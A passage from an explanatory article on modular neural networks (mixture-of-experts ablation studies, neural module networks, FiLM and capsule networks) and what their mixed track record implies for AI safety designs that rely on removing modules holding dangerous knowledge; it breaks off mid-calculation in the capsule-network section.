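# Modular neural networks: why they mostly lost, where they survived, and what that means for AI safety designs

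## What makes a network modular

A modular neural network is made of parts, called modules, each with its own parameters and a distinct job. In a monolithic network, all the parameters train together and work as one piece, with no designed division of labour. Researchers have built modular networks since at least the early 1990s, for much the same reasons that engineers build modular software and computer hardware, but monolithic networks have usually beaten them. Several AI safety proposals have since revived the idea. They depend on modules that a developer can remove or restrict access to, such as one that holds dangerous knowledge. People use "modular" to mean at least three different things, and whether these proposals face the same pressures as the older designs depends a good deal on which meaning applies.

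### Parameters, layers and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between simple units called neurons. The neurons sit in layers, and each layer transforms the output of the layer before it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an image model, the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These features come out of training rather than being written by hand.

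To train a network, a program feeds it an example, measures how wrong the output is, and computes the gradient. The gradient is a list of how much the error would change if each parameter alone rose slightly. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error and repeats this with the next example.

End-to-end training applies this procedure to every part of a system at once, using only the error of the final output. Its great advantage, according to *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017), is that every step serves the final goal. Nobody has to invent a separate target for each part. The deep learning revival began with networks that researchers trained one layer at a time, but end-to-end training made that method obsolete within about a decade.

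### Modules, a router and a rule for combining

The most general description of modular networks comes from Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023), in the survey *Modular Deep Learning*. Modules do the computing. A router, which may be a fixed rule or a small network of its own, gives each module a score for the input at hand. A combination rule then merges the modules' outputs. With a weighted sum as the combination rule, the whole scheme fits in one line:

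$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j(x)\, f_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f_j(x)$ is the output of module $j$, $\alpha_j(x)$ is the router's score for that module, and $y$ is the combined output. A network can also combine the outputs in other ways, such as with an additional small network that learns how to merge them. Many designs add shared parameters that belong to no module.

If module 1 doubles its input and module 2 adds four to it, they produce 6 and 7 for the input 3. With router scores of 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 = 6.25. This is soft routing, in which every module runs and the scores set how much each one contributes to the output. In hard routing, each score is either 0 or 1. With scores of 1 and 0, the output is 6 and module 2 need not run, which saves computation. However, gradient descent cannot directly learn an all-or-nothing choice, so designers use workarounds.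 A common compromise is to score every module but run only the few with the highest scores.

The same numbers show how end-to-end training can disrupt a division of labour. Suppose the correct answer for the input 3 is 7, which module 2 already produces. The error is computed from the combined output, 6.25, which is too low, so the gradient pushes both modules' outputs upward, each in proportion to its score. Module 2 therefore moves away from the right answer to compensate for module 1. Different pairs of module outputs can also give the correct total. Outputs of 7 and 7 do, and so do outputs of 0 and 28, even though neither module in the second pair is right on its own. Examples with other scores would narrow the possibilities, but the procedure does not require each module to make sense alone.

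Glasmachers argued that the structure of a designed network only suggests the role its designer intends for each module, and that nothing forces the module to learn that role or to learn only that. He also found that joint training could fail outright. He chained together tiny networks of 94 weights each, which only had to pass their input through unchanged. Each network added to the chain made training take roughly ten times as long, and with five of them, eight runs out of ten had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. Glasmachers expected such problems to prevent end-to-end training, in its existing form, from remaining the only method, though he had no replacement to offer. It was still the standard method in 2023, when a survey by Pfeiffer and colleagues reported that developers trained the best models as fully shared networks and added modules, if at all, afterwards. Ruder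 called these models "monoliths" in a blog summary of the survey.

### Three things "modular" can mean

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) likens modularity to artistic beauty, because people agree that it matters but struggle to define it. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) attributes the difficulty to the number of properties the term covers, including replaceability, reusability, independence and specialisation. Researchers typically keep one or two of these and call the result modular.

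In the weakest sense, a network is modular if its diagram shows separate blocks. Almost every neural network meets this definition, since layers are blocks. A stronger sense requires that only some of the blocks run on each input, as in hard routing. The sense that matters most for safety is separability, which means that a part can be removed, replaced or used alone with a predictable effect on the rest.

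A network can have separate blocks, and run only some of them on each input, without being separable. For example, a network might have three modules whose outputs are always 1, 2 and 3, a router that picks two of them for each kind of question, and a combination rule that adds the two outputs. The sums in the third column are the correct answers.

| Kind of question | Modules that run | Output | Output without module 1 | Output without module 2 |
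|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chemistry | 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A developer now wants to remove the network's French. Deleting module 1 spoils French and arithmetic, deleting module 2 spoils French and chemistry, and deleting both spoils everything. Yet a copy of the network with only modules 1 and 2 still answers French questions correctly. So keeping a capability by itself and removing it by itself are different tests, and a network may pass only one of them.

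Real networks fail in similar ways. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from trained image classifiers. In VGG, a conventional network in which each layer feeds only the next, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network, where each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, deleting one of 54 blocks usually made no noticeable difference. The blocks overlap so heavily that deleting any one of them removes no particular ability, so this kind of separability is little help to someone who wants to remove a capability.

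Dividing a network into blocks is not enough to make the blocks take on separate jobs, even when the task divides neatly. Béna and Goodman tested this with two connected sub-networks that each saw one handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if they matched in parity (both odd or both even) and the other if they did not. Each half could have recognised its own digit and passed the other half a single bit. Yet on two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves were present. Their later paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), adds that the halves specialised mainly when neurons or connections were scarce, and that strong correlation between the two digits prevented specialisation. These are toy networks, so the results are weak evidence about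 how often large models specialise.

For large models, the evidence comes from mixture-of-experts systems, language models in which a router picks a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer, 8 of them active at a time, then kept only the experts most relevant to a given subject. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 15 with an eighth left. They attribute this to standard experts specialising in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation, so that a passage on any subject uses most of them. Their own variant, EMO, was trained to make all the tokens in a document draw on a shared pool of experts, and with the same cuts it lost only about 1 and 3 points respectively.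 Its architecture was identical to the standard model's, so the separability came from the training objective.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran the removal test on Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters that also uses 8 of 128 experts per token. Before switching anything off, they fixed six groups of 16 experts, which the router favoured for mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They then ablated each group, meaning they switched it off. A group counted as a module if removing it hurt its own area more than removing 16 random experts did, and if the worst damage to any other area was at most a third of the damage to its own. This is a workable definition of separability, and only the Arabic group met it under their stricter statistical rule. Without that group, the model's perplexity on Arabic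 text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) rose from 8 to 49, while the damage to other languages was far smaller.

The other five results show how easily a developer who checked a single measure could have declared a module removable when it wasn't. A looser rule also passed Spanish and mathematics, Spanish by a margin of 0.002. The mathematics group looked separable when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution. But when they counted correct answers, switching the group off cut the mathematics score by 16 points and a general reasoning score by 11. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the figures are rough. The results also come from one model, and Salomone and colleagues do not claim that one in six is a typical rate.

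### Why researchers wanted separable parts

Researchers hoped modularity would have practical benefits, including reuse and learning without forgetting. A developer who adapts a large model to a new task can store one small module instead of a second copy of the model. Training a network on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned from earlier ones, and giving each task its own parameters protects that earlier learning.

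Researchers also hoped separable parts would allow systematic generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar elements. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a South American language which had no annotated data for training a grammatical parser. Researchers could train one module on Guaraní and another on parsing in other languages, then combine them to parse Guaraní without any training examples of that task.

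Another attraction of modularity was easier inspection. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) argues that errors are easier to locate and fix when each function has its own place. The last hope was that if a capability lived in one module, deleting the module would delete the capability. Many safety designs depend on this.

Removing a module has stricter requirements than reusing one. A reusable module only has to work where someone plugs it in, and it does no harm if other parts of the network have learned the same skill. But if they have, removing the module won't remove the skill. Success with reusable modules is therefore weak evidence that removable ones will work.

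Ordinary training does not seem to produce these benefits. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched trained networks for the weights responsible for particular functions and found that common architectures failed to reuse their sub-networks. So designers have to build the modularity in. Amer and Maul point out that this requires dividing the problem into sensible parts, then choosing the number of modules, their sizes and their connections. The division is hard to get right because people usually turn to neural networks for problems they understand poorly.

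### What counts as winning

Whether a modular design has won depends on three measures. The first is accuracy for a given amount of compute, which is how researchers usually compare architectures. The second is adoption, meaning whether people use the design in working systems after the original paper. The third is whether the design keeps its intended property, such as separable parts, after training at the scale where people use it.

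Separability and wide adoption do not always go together. EMO is separable, but the complete model scored slightly below the standard one on four of five groups of tests (12.0 against 13.9 on grade-school mathematics problems, for instance) and slightly above it on the fifth. It is also a research model with 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Command A+, so its separability at larger scale remains untested. Standard mixture-of-experts models have clearly been adopted, and developers have built them with hundreds of billions of parameters. But in the standard model that Wang and colleagues trained, the experts for a single subject could not handle that subject without the other experts.

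## Neural module networks

A neural module network assembles a different network for each question from a shared stock of small modules. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. "Where is the dog?" shares one step with "What colour is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?", so a module that finds dogs could serve every question about dogs. Networks built this way might also handle new combinations of familiar steps. In some tests they did so better than monolithic networks, but mostly when people supplied the plan for connecting the modules. Monolithic networks meanwhile caught up on the main benchmark without such a plan.

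### From a question to an answer

The modules pass information to each other mainly as heatmaps, which are grids laid over the picture with high numbers at the places that matter. Andreas and colleagues defined five types of module, and later papers gave them plainer names.

| Job | 2015 name | Later name | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate something in the picture | attend | find | picture | heatmap |
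| Shift the heatmap, for example upward | re-attend | relocate | heatmap | heatmap |
| Merge two heatmaps | combine | and, or | two heatmaps | heatmap |
| Answer from the picture at the marked places | classify | describe | picture and heatmap | answer |
| Answer from the heatmap alone | measure | exist, count | heatmap | answer |

Each type of module comes in many versions, each with its own weights, so the module that finds red things is separate from the one that finds circles. The system for ordinary photographs had 1,995 such modules and connected them in more than 66,000 different ways.

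Take the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" A standard grammar parser works out which words depend on which, and hand-written rules reduce the result to a short expression, roughly is(red, above(circle)). Further rules turn this into a layout, the plan that says which modules to use and how to connect them. "Red" and "circle" become find modules. "Above" acts on a single thing, the circle, so it becomes a relocate module. An "and" module joins the two branches, and since the answer must be yes or no, the last module checks whether anything is left:

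`exist(and(find[red], relocate[above](find[circle])))`

Suppose the picture is a three-by-three grid with a red square in the top left corner, a blue circle directly below it and a green triangle in the bottom right corner. In idealised form, the modules produce these heatmaps:

| Module | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| find red | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| find circle | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
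| relocate above | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| and | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

The final heatmap is not empty, so the answer is yes. If the square and the triangle swapped places, "find red" would mark only the bottom right corner, the "and" module would return zeros everywhere, and the answer would be no.

Training pushes the "find red" module towards looking for red because its weights are used in every question that mentions red, and in no others. The design doesn't guarantee that the module will do this, since its name is only a label and all the modules in a layout train end-to-end.

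This worked well on SHAPES, a set of 244 yes/no questions about simple pictures of coloured shapes. The module network answered 90.6% correctly, against 65.3% for a monolithic network and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. When Andreas and colleagues removed the most complex questions from the training set, the network still got 89.7% of them right, so it generalised to longer chains of steps than it was trained on.

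Photographs were harder, and from the beginning the modular design needed a monolithic network alongside it to beat earlier systems on such realistic data. On VQA, a large collection of questions about everyday pictures, the module network alone scored 42.7%. An LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, scored 48.8% without seeing the pictures. The full system therefore combined the two and scored 54.8%, about a point above the best earlier result. The LSTM kept information that the parsing rules discarded. For instance, the rules turned both "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" into what(fly), although the right answers might be "kite" and "kites". The LSTM also supplied sensible guesses, such as that a bear is probably brown.

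### Learning the layout

Its other weakness was the parser. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses by hand and found that the parser handled most simple questions correctly but often included irrelevant words when parsing complicated ones. For example, it turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into be(people, likely).

The problem grew with *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a benchmark designed to test reasoning rather than guessing. It has 100,000 computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders and almost a million questions, many of them long. One asks for the size of a cylinder to the left of a metal object that is to the left of a sphere. The designers balanced the answers so that the wording of a question reveals little about its answer. Each question also comes with a program, a list of the steps that lead to the answer.

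An improved module network from 2016 used the parser to propose several layouts and then ranked them. When its rules produced nothing usable, it used a simple default network instead. In tests, this happened with 7.8% of a sample of VQA questions and 28.9% of a sample from CLEVR. The rules suited VQA's short questions, and researchers would have had to rewrite them for each new kind of question.

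In 2017 two groups replaced the parser with a learned predictor. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, trained an LSTM to read the question and write out a layout, one module name at a time. For each module, it also chose which words of the question to pass on, so a single find module could look for red things or circles depending on the words it received. They called the system N2NMN. Choosing a layout is all-or-nothing, like hard routing, so they needed a workaround and minimised the average error over layouts drawn at random from the predictor:

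$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{l \sim p(l \mid q;\,\theta)}\left[\tilde{L}(\theta, l; q, I)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $I$ the picture, $l$ a layout, $p(l \mid q;\theta)$ the probability the predictor assigns to that layout, $\tilde{L}$ the error of the resulting answer, and $\theta$ all the system's parameters. In practice, the training program samples one layout, runs it, and makes that layout more likely if the answer was better than usual.

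The predictor and the modules are hard to train together because each depends on the other. A good layout earns no reward until the modules work, and the modules can't learn their functions from bad layouts. Trained from scratch, N2NMN scored 69.0% on CLEVR and did no better than chance on questions that compare an attribute of two objects. Hu and colleagues raised the score to 78.9% by first training the predictor to imitate layouts they had derived from CLEVR's programs. Letting the predictor then search freely for layouts raised it to 83.7%.

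In one example from Hu and colleagues, joint training blurred the division of labour between modules. The question was about something to the right of a red metallic object, and the module that should have found the red object also responded to the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggest that it concentrated on the left half of the picture because the next module would look to the right of whatever it found. This made sense for the system as a whole, but the module was no longer simply finding red metallic things. Glasmachers had warned that nothing forces a module to keep to its intended role.

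*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) removed more of the hand design. Its program generator writes a program for each question, and an execution engine runs the program with modules that share the same internal structure and differ only in their weights. Trained on all 700,000 program labels, the system reached 96.9% accuracy on CLEVR. It reached 95.4% with 18,000 labels and 88.6% with 9,000. The 18,000 labels cover at most 4% of the distinct programs in CLEVR, so the generator had not simply memorised the programs.

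Still, the learned planner generalised badly from short questions to long ones. When Johnson and colleagues trained the system only on short questions, it scored 95.9% on short ones and 55.3% on long ones. A monolithic network trained on the same short questions scored 74.2% and 64.3%. The planner had learned to favour short programs. When the researchers then trained it on both kinds of question, without program labels and without changing the modules, the system's score on long questions rose to 77.8%. The modules could evidently work in longer chains, but the planner, itself a monolithic network, had not learned to write those chains from short questions alone.

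### FiLM and the return of the monolithic network

Later the same year, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, overtook these systems with a network that had no modules, no layouts and no program labels. An image network represents a picture as a stack of feature maps, grids that each record where some feature occurs. In FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, a second network reads the question and produces two numbers for each feature map, a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$. Every value $F$ in that map then becomes

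$$\mathrm{FiLM}(F) = \gamma F + \beta$$

and a standard step afterwards sets negative results to zero. Suppose a map has the values 1, 4 and 6 at three places. A scale of 2 with no shift doubles them to 2, 8 and 12. A scale of 0 with no shift switches the map off. A scale of −1 with a shift of 5 gives 4, 1 and −1, which becomes 4, 1 and 0, so the map now responds most where the feature is weakest. The main model applied this to 128 maps in each of four blocks, so a question controlled the image network through 1,024 numbers.

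The CLEVR results, as Perez and colleagues tabulate them, were:

| System | Program labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention, an earlier monolithic network | none | 76.6% |
| N2NMN | layouts derived from the programs | 83.7% |
| Program generator and execution engine | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| Humans | none | 92.6% |
| Program generator and execution engine | 700,000 | 96.9% |
| FiLM | none | 97.7% |

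The human figure comes from 5,500 questions, with a majority vote among three crowd workers on each.

Module networks lost partly because of the training data they needed. *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* (Pahuja, Fu and colleagues, 2019) lists two later systems that did better than FiLM. TbD, a module network, reached 99.1%, and MAC, a monolithic network that works through a question in repeated steps, reached 98.9%. The best modular design was therefore 0.2 points ahead, but unlike MAC it needed program labels, which are step-by-step plans for answering the training questions. CLEVR has these plans because a program wrote its questions. For questions that people ask, someone would have to write the plans by hand.

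Modules helped even less on real photographs. N2NMN scored 64.9% on VQA, while the monolithic system that won the 2016 VQA challenge scored 64.7% with the same image features.

Having a fixed set of modules was another limitation. Johnson and colleagues had asked crowd workers to write questions about CLEVR pictures that would be hard for a smart robot to answer. Before extra training, FiLM answered 56.6% of these correctly and the modular program generator 54.0%. After both systems trained their language-reading parts on some of the new questions, FiLM reached 75.9% and the program generator 66.6%. The program generator could only rearrange its existing operations. It had no module for picking out unique shapes, for example, so it could not properly answer a question about the object with a unique shape. FiLM could adjust its feature maps in new ways, which probably explains part of the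 gap.

Perez and colleagues also found that FiLM's scales and shifts clustered by the operation each question required, which they describe as "a sort of function-based modularity". But the clusters are different settings of one shared network. Because these settings have no parameters of their own that a developer could remove or replace, FiLM is specialised but not modular in the sense used here.

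Other researchers tried to keep the modules and drop the layout labels. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) used soft routing between modules at every step, so ordinary gradient descent could train the whole system. It reached 93.0% without layout labels and 96.5% with them. Pahuja and colleagues also learned the arithmetic inside each module and got about 90%, slightly below their own rerun of Hu and colleagues' system. Both results were respectable, but each system replaced some human design with learning and lost some accuracy, and MAC still did better without any modules.

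The 2018 study also tested whether modules make a network easier to inspect. People rated the clarity of the intermediate steps of the soft-layout network and of MAC on a scale from 1 to 4. The modular network averaged 3.3 to 3.5, and MAC 2.5. They then used the same steps to predict whether the network would answer correctly (guessing would give 50%). They were right 62.5% of the time for the modular network trained without expert layouts, 54.5% for the one trained with them, and 56.5% for MAC. With margins of error of about seven points, only the first figure is clearly better than guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network trained on expert layouts had learned to produce plausible plans that did not reflect how it reached its answers. This matters for anyone who hopes to check an AI system by reading its modules, because the version that people rated clearest was also the one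 whose failures they predicted worst.

### Where modules generalised better

These scores mostly measure performance on questions much like those in training. The main strength of modules was supposed to be systematic generalisation. The evidence on that is more favourable to them, although the early results were not.

CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR, tests whether models generalise to new combinations of shape and colour. During training, cubes come in four colours and cylinders in four others, and the test swaps the two sets. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7% for the program generator and its modules, and from 98.3% to 75.6% for FiLM, so explicit modules did not help. Johnson and colleagues argue convincingly that if a network has never seen a red cube, nothing in its training requires it to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. Dividing the work into steps does not correct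 what a step has learned from biased examples.

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues designed a cleaner test, SQOOP, in *Systematic Generalization* (2018). Each picture contains five scattered letters or digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the character named first in a training question is always paired with the same second character. That leaves 36 × 4 = 144 questions for training, under 3% of the total, and the other 4,896 for the test. The training set still has about a million examples, but they cover only those 144 questions. A network can do well on them by learning each pair as a unit, and will then fail on new pairs.

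A module network with a tree-shaped layout solved even this version almost perfectly. One module handles the first character, another handles the second, and a third uses both results to check the relation. MAC got 13.7% of the test questions wrong on average, and FiLM 34.7%. MAC's results varied widely, however, and 3 of its 15 runs had error rates of about 0.5%. Those runs show that a monolithic network can find the general solution, although MAC did so unreliably.

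The layout mattered as much as the modules. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same three modules in a chain, one after another, the network did barely better than chance on new pairs, and worse than FiLM. They then let training choose between the tree and the chain. Some runs used residual modules, which have separate weights for each word, and others used find modules, which share their weights and use the word only to scale features, much as FiLM does. The results on the hardest version depended heavily on the starting point:

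| Starting probability of the tree | Modules | Final probability of the tree | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | residual | 8% | 31.9% |
| 10% | find | 0% | 47.5% |
| 50% | residual | 56% | 1.6% |
| 50% | find | 94% | 0.8% |
| 90% | residual | 96% | 0.2% |
| 90% | find | 100% | 0.4% |

Starting from even odds, the residual network never settled on the tree, though its errors were still low. Starting from 10%, neither type of module found the tree. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even 10% would be a very lucky start in practice, because realistic questions allow an enormous number of layouts. Training probably failed to find the tree because a chain can also learn the training questions, so the tree has little advantage in training error.

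They also fixed the tree and let training decide which words each module received. The average error was 27.2% on the hardest version, where each character had one partner, but it fell to 2.8% when each had two, and nine out of ten runs were almost perfect. MAC's error with two partners was still 9.2%. So a partly learned module network may need less variety in its training data than a monolithic one, though it still needs some.

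Even with the right layout, a designer has to decide how much work each module should do. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) supplied correct layouts and compared a single module for all sub-tasks, one for each group of related sub-tasks (such as those involving colour), and one for each sub-task. They made this comparison at three stages: the encoder that first processes the picture, the modules in the middle, and the classifier that gives the answer. Grouping worked best, especially in the encoder, which earlier designs had usually shared across all sub-tasks. On some tests with coloured digits, the way sub-tasks were divided among modules changed accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and ten times as much training data did not raise accuracy on new combinations.

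On CLEVR-CoGenT, separate encoders for eight groups of sub-tasks raised accuracy on the new combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on familiar combinations from 98.0% to 94.4%. Ordinary benchmarks test only familiar combinations, so a developer who chose between the two designs by their standard CLEVR scores would have picked the one that generalises worse. The gain on new combinations was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions about what shape an object is, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two objects have the same shape.

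### Programs written by language models

In 2023 the learned layout returned, without needing program labels or joint training. The 2025 survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* describes how Gupta and Kembhavi's VisProg used the language model GPT-3 to turn instructions into short programs. The programs call existing vision models, image-processing functions and logical operators, with no task-specific training. ViperGPT, by Surís and colleagues, used the code-writing model Codex to write ordinary Python, which can also count, sort and choose between cases.

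In these systems the language model serves as the layout predictor, and the vision models are the modules. Each part is trained before the system is assembled, so no shared training signal can make their roles less distinct, as it did in N2NMN. A developer could in principle replace the object detector without retraining anything else, which makes these parts easier to separate than those of the jointly trained networks.

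The fixed set of modules remained a problem, however. According to *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026), VisProg needs a new module for every new type of question. *PyVision* (2025) adds that the outside vision models become a bottleneck, since a program can only work with what they detect. It instead lets a multimodal model, one trained on both images and text, write new tools in Python as needed, and names GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 as capable of this. The monolithic model examines the picture itself and decides which tools to build.

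Few studies directly compare the 2023 systems with the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026, so it is hard to say how much their accuracy differs. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) notes that several of the earlier best results on BLINK, a test of visual perception, came from methods that use no tools. This suggests that tools are not essential for good performance, but it is not a head-to-head comparison. The direction of research is clearer, since *From Structure to Synergy* (2026), a survey of perception in multimodal models, finds only "a small number of works" that use language-model-written programs for such tasks.

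Some projects train a single model to reproduce the modular behaviour. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) describes one, VPD, which trains smaller models to reproduce the tool use and step-by-step reasoning of visual programs. Others use reinforcement learning to teach multimodal models when to call a tool. A few still rely on explicit programs. *VisualCoding* (2026) refines one program for a family of tasks by testing it on labelled examples, then freezes it for reuse. The program's valid outputs become the final answers.

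## Capsule networks

Training mostly determines what each capsule in a capsule network does, whereas the designers of neural module networks chose each module's function themselves. A capsule is a small group of neurons that describes one object or part of an object, such as a nose. Its output is a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length gives the probability that the object or part is in the picture. Its direction gives the pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties such as texture. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had argued since 1979 that people see objects as hierarchies of parts, and he wanted neural networks to do the same.

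Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) built the first complete capsule network in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* to fix a weakness of convolutional networks, then the standard design for images. A convolutional network applies the same feature detectors at every position, so it can recognise an eye anywhere in an image. But it needs more detectors or more training pictures to recognise eyes that are rotated, stretched or skewed. The number of combinations to cover grows exponentially with the number of properties that vary, so ten settings for each of four properties make 10,000 combinations.

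Capsules avoid this by storing the relationship between a part and a whole, which stays the same from any viewpoint. The network uses the pose of a nose to predict the pose of the face, and does the same with the mouth. If the head tilts, both parts tilt with it and their predictions still agree, but shuffling pieces of the picture makes the predictions conflict. The network therefore treats agreement between parts as evidence that the whole is there.

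For each picture, the active capsules and the connections between them should form what Hinton calls a parse tree, with small parts at the bottom and whole objects at the top. Such a network would be usefully modular, since each capsule would have one job that a person could name.

### Routing by agreement

Suppose capsule $i$ in a lower layer has the output $u_i$. For every capsule $j$ in the layer above, the network stores a matrix $W_{ij}$ that turns this output into a prediction, or vote, about the whole:

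$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i$$

The lower capsule then divides its output among the upper capsules. Its share for capsule $j$ is the coupling weight

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}$$

The scores $b_{ij}$ start at zero, so the shares start equal. They always add up to 1, which makes the upper capsules compete for each part. Each upper capsule adds up its weighted votes, and a squashing function shortens the result to a length below 1 without changing its direction:

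$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i} \qquad\qquad v_j = \frac{\lVert s_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j\rVert}$$

A sum of length 3 becomes an output of length 0.9, and a sum of length 0.1 becomes about 0.01. Finally, each score rises by the scalar product of the vote and the output, which is large when both are long and point the same way:

$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

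The new scores give new shares, and the process repeats. Sabour and colleagues used three rounds. Training fixes the matrices, but the network recomputes the shares for each picture. This is soft routing without a separate router, since the shares come from the votes.

Suppose two lower capsules have found a spout and a handle, and two upper capsules represent a teapot and a watering can. The handle is opposite the spout, as on a teapot, while this kind of watering can has its handle on top. Suppose also that the direction (0, 2) means "upright" and (2, 0) means "lying on its side". Both parts fit an upright teapot. The spout also fits an upright watering can, but the handle fits a watering can lying on its side.

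| | Teapot | Watering can |
|---|---|---|
| Vote from the spout | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Vote from the handle | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Starting share from each part | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Length after squashing | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Increase in each score | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| New share from each part | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Length after the next round | 0.87 | 0.48 |

After one update, both parts send about two thirds of their output to the teapot. The watering can's activation weakens, although each vote for it was as long as each vote for the teapot.

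### Results on small pictures

The 2017 network was shallow. An ordinary convolutional layer fed 1,152 lower capsules, and these fed ten upper capsules, one for each digit. The network chose the digit whose capsule had the longest vector. During training, a second network redrew the digit from the correct capsule's 16 numbers, which encouraged the capsule to record the digit's shape. When Sabour and colleagues changed one number at a time, the redrawn digit became wider, thicker or more slanted, so the upper capsules encoded something like a pose.

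The table compares capsule networks' error rates with those of ordinary convolutional networks that the same researchers trained. The last two rows are from the 2018 version.

| Test | Capsules | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single handwritten digits | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| MultiMNIST, pairs of overlapping digits | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| affNIST, slightly rotated and skewed digits | 21% | 34% |
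| smallNORB, toys photographed from many angles | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| smallNORB, unfamiliar directions only | 13.5% | 20% |

The convolutional network had over four times as many parameters as the capsule network on MNIST, and over twice as many on the overlapping digits. For affNIST, the two networks were similar in size, and the researchers stopped training when both did equally well on ordinary digits. The gap there therefore reflects how well each network classified digits with distortions that were not in its training data.

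On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, capsules had no such advantage. Seven capsule networks together misclassified 10.6% of the images, roughly the same error rate as the first convolutional networks tried on CIFAR-10 several years earlier. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the backgrounds. A capsule network tends to model everything in a picture, and photographs contain far more clutter than a digit on a black square.

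The 2017 results also show how much routing contributed. With one round, every share stays equal, so the network does no real routing. Going from one round to three made very little difference on MNIST, where errors fell from 29 to 25 in 10,000 with the redrawing task and rose from 34 to 35 without it. But on overlapping digits, three rounds cut the error rate from 7.5% to 5.2%. That task required working out which strokes belonged to which digit, which Hinton had designed routing to do.

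*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) redesigned both the capsule and the routing. Each capsule had a separate number for the probability that its part was present, and a four-by-four matrix for the pose. The relationship between two capsules could then be stored as another four-by-four matrix, which has 16 weights, whereas turning one list of 16 numbers into another would take 256. The new routing searched for tight clusters of votes by fitting a bell curve to the votes for each upper capsule, giving each vote mainly to the curves that fitted it best, and repeating both steps.

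On smallNORB, this network beat a convolutional network with 4.2 million parameters while using only 310,000, and it also beat the best published error rate, 2.56%. Its error depended heavily on the number of routing rounds, falling from 9.7% with one round to 1.8% with three, then rising to 3.9% with five. The best evidence that capsules worked as intended comes from the test on unfamiliar directions, for which Hinton and colleagues again first matched the two networks' performance on familiar ones.

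However, the smallNORB images show plain toys without backgrounds. On CIFAR-10 the new network misclassified 11.9% of images, so it had not closed the gap on ordinary photographs. Hinton and colleagues planned to build an efficient version and test much larger networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes.

### The cost of a capsule layer

The 2017 design needs a separate matrix for every pair of lower and upper capsules. With 8 numbers in each lower capsule and 16 in each upper one, each matrix has 8 × 16 = 128 weights, so the single layer of routing on MNIST has

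$$1{,}152 \times 10 \times 8 \times 16 = 1{,}474{,}560$$

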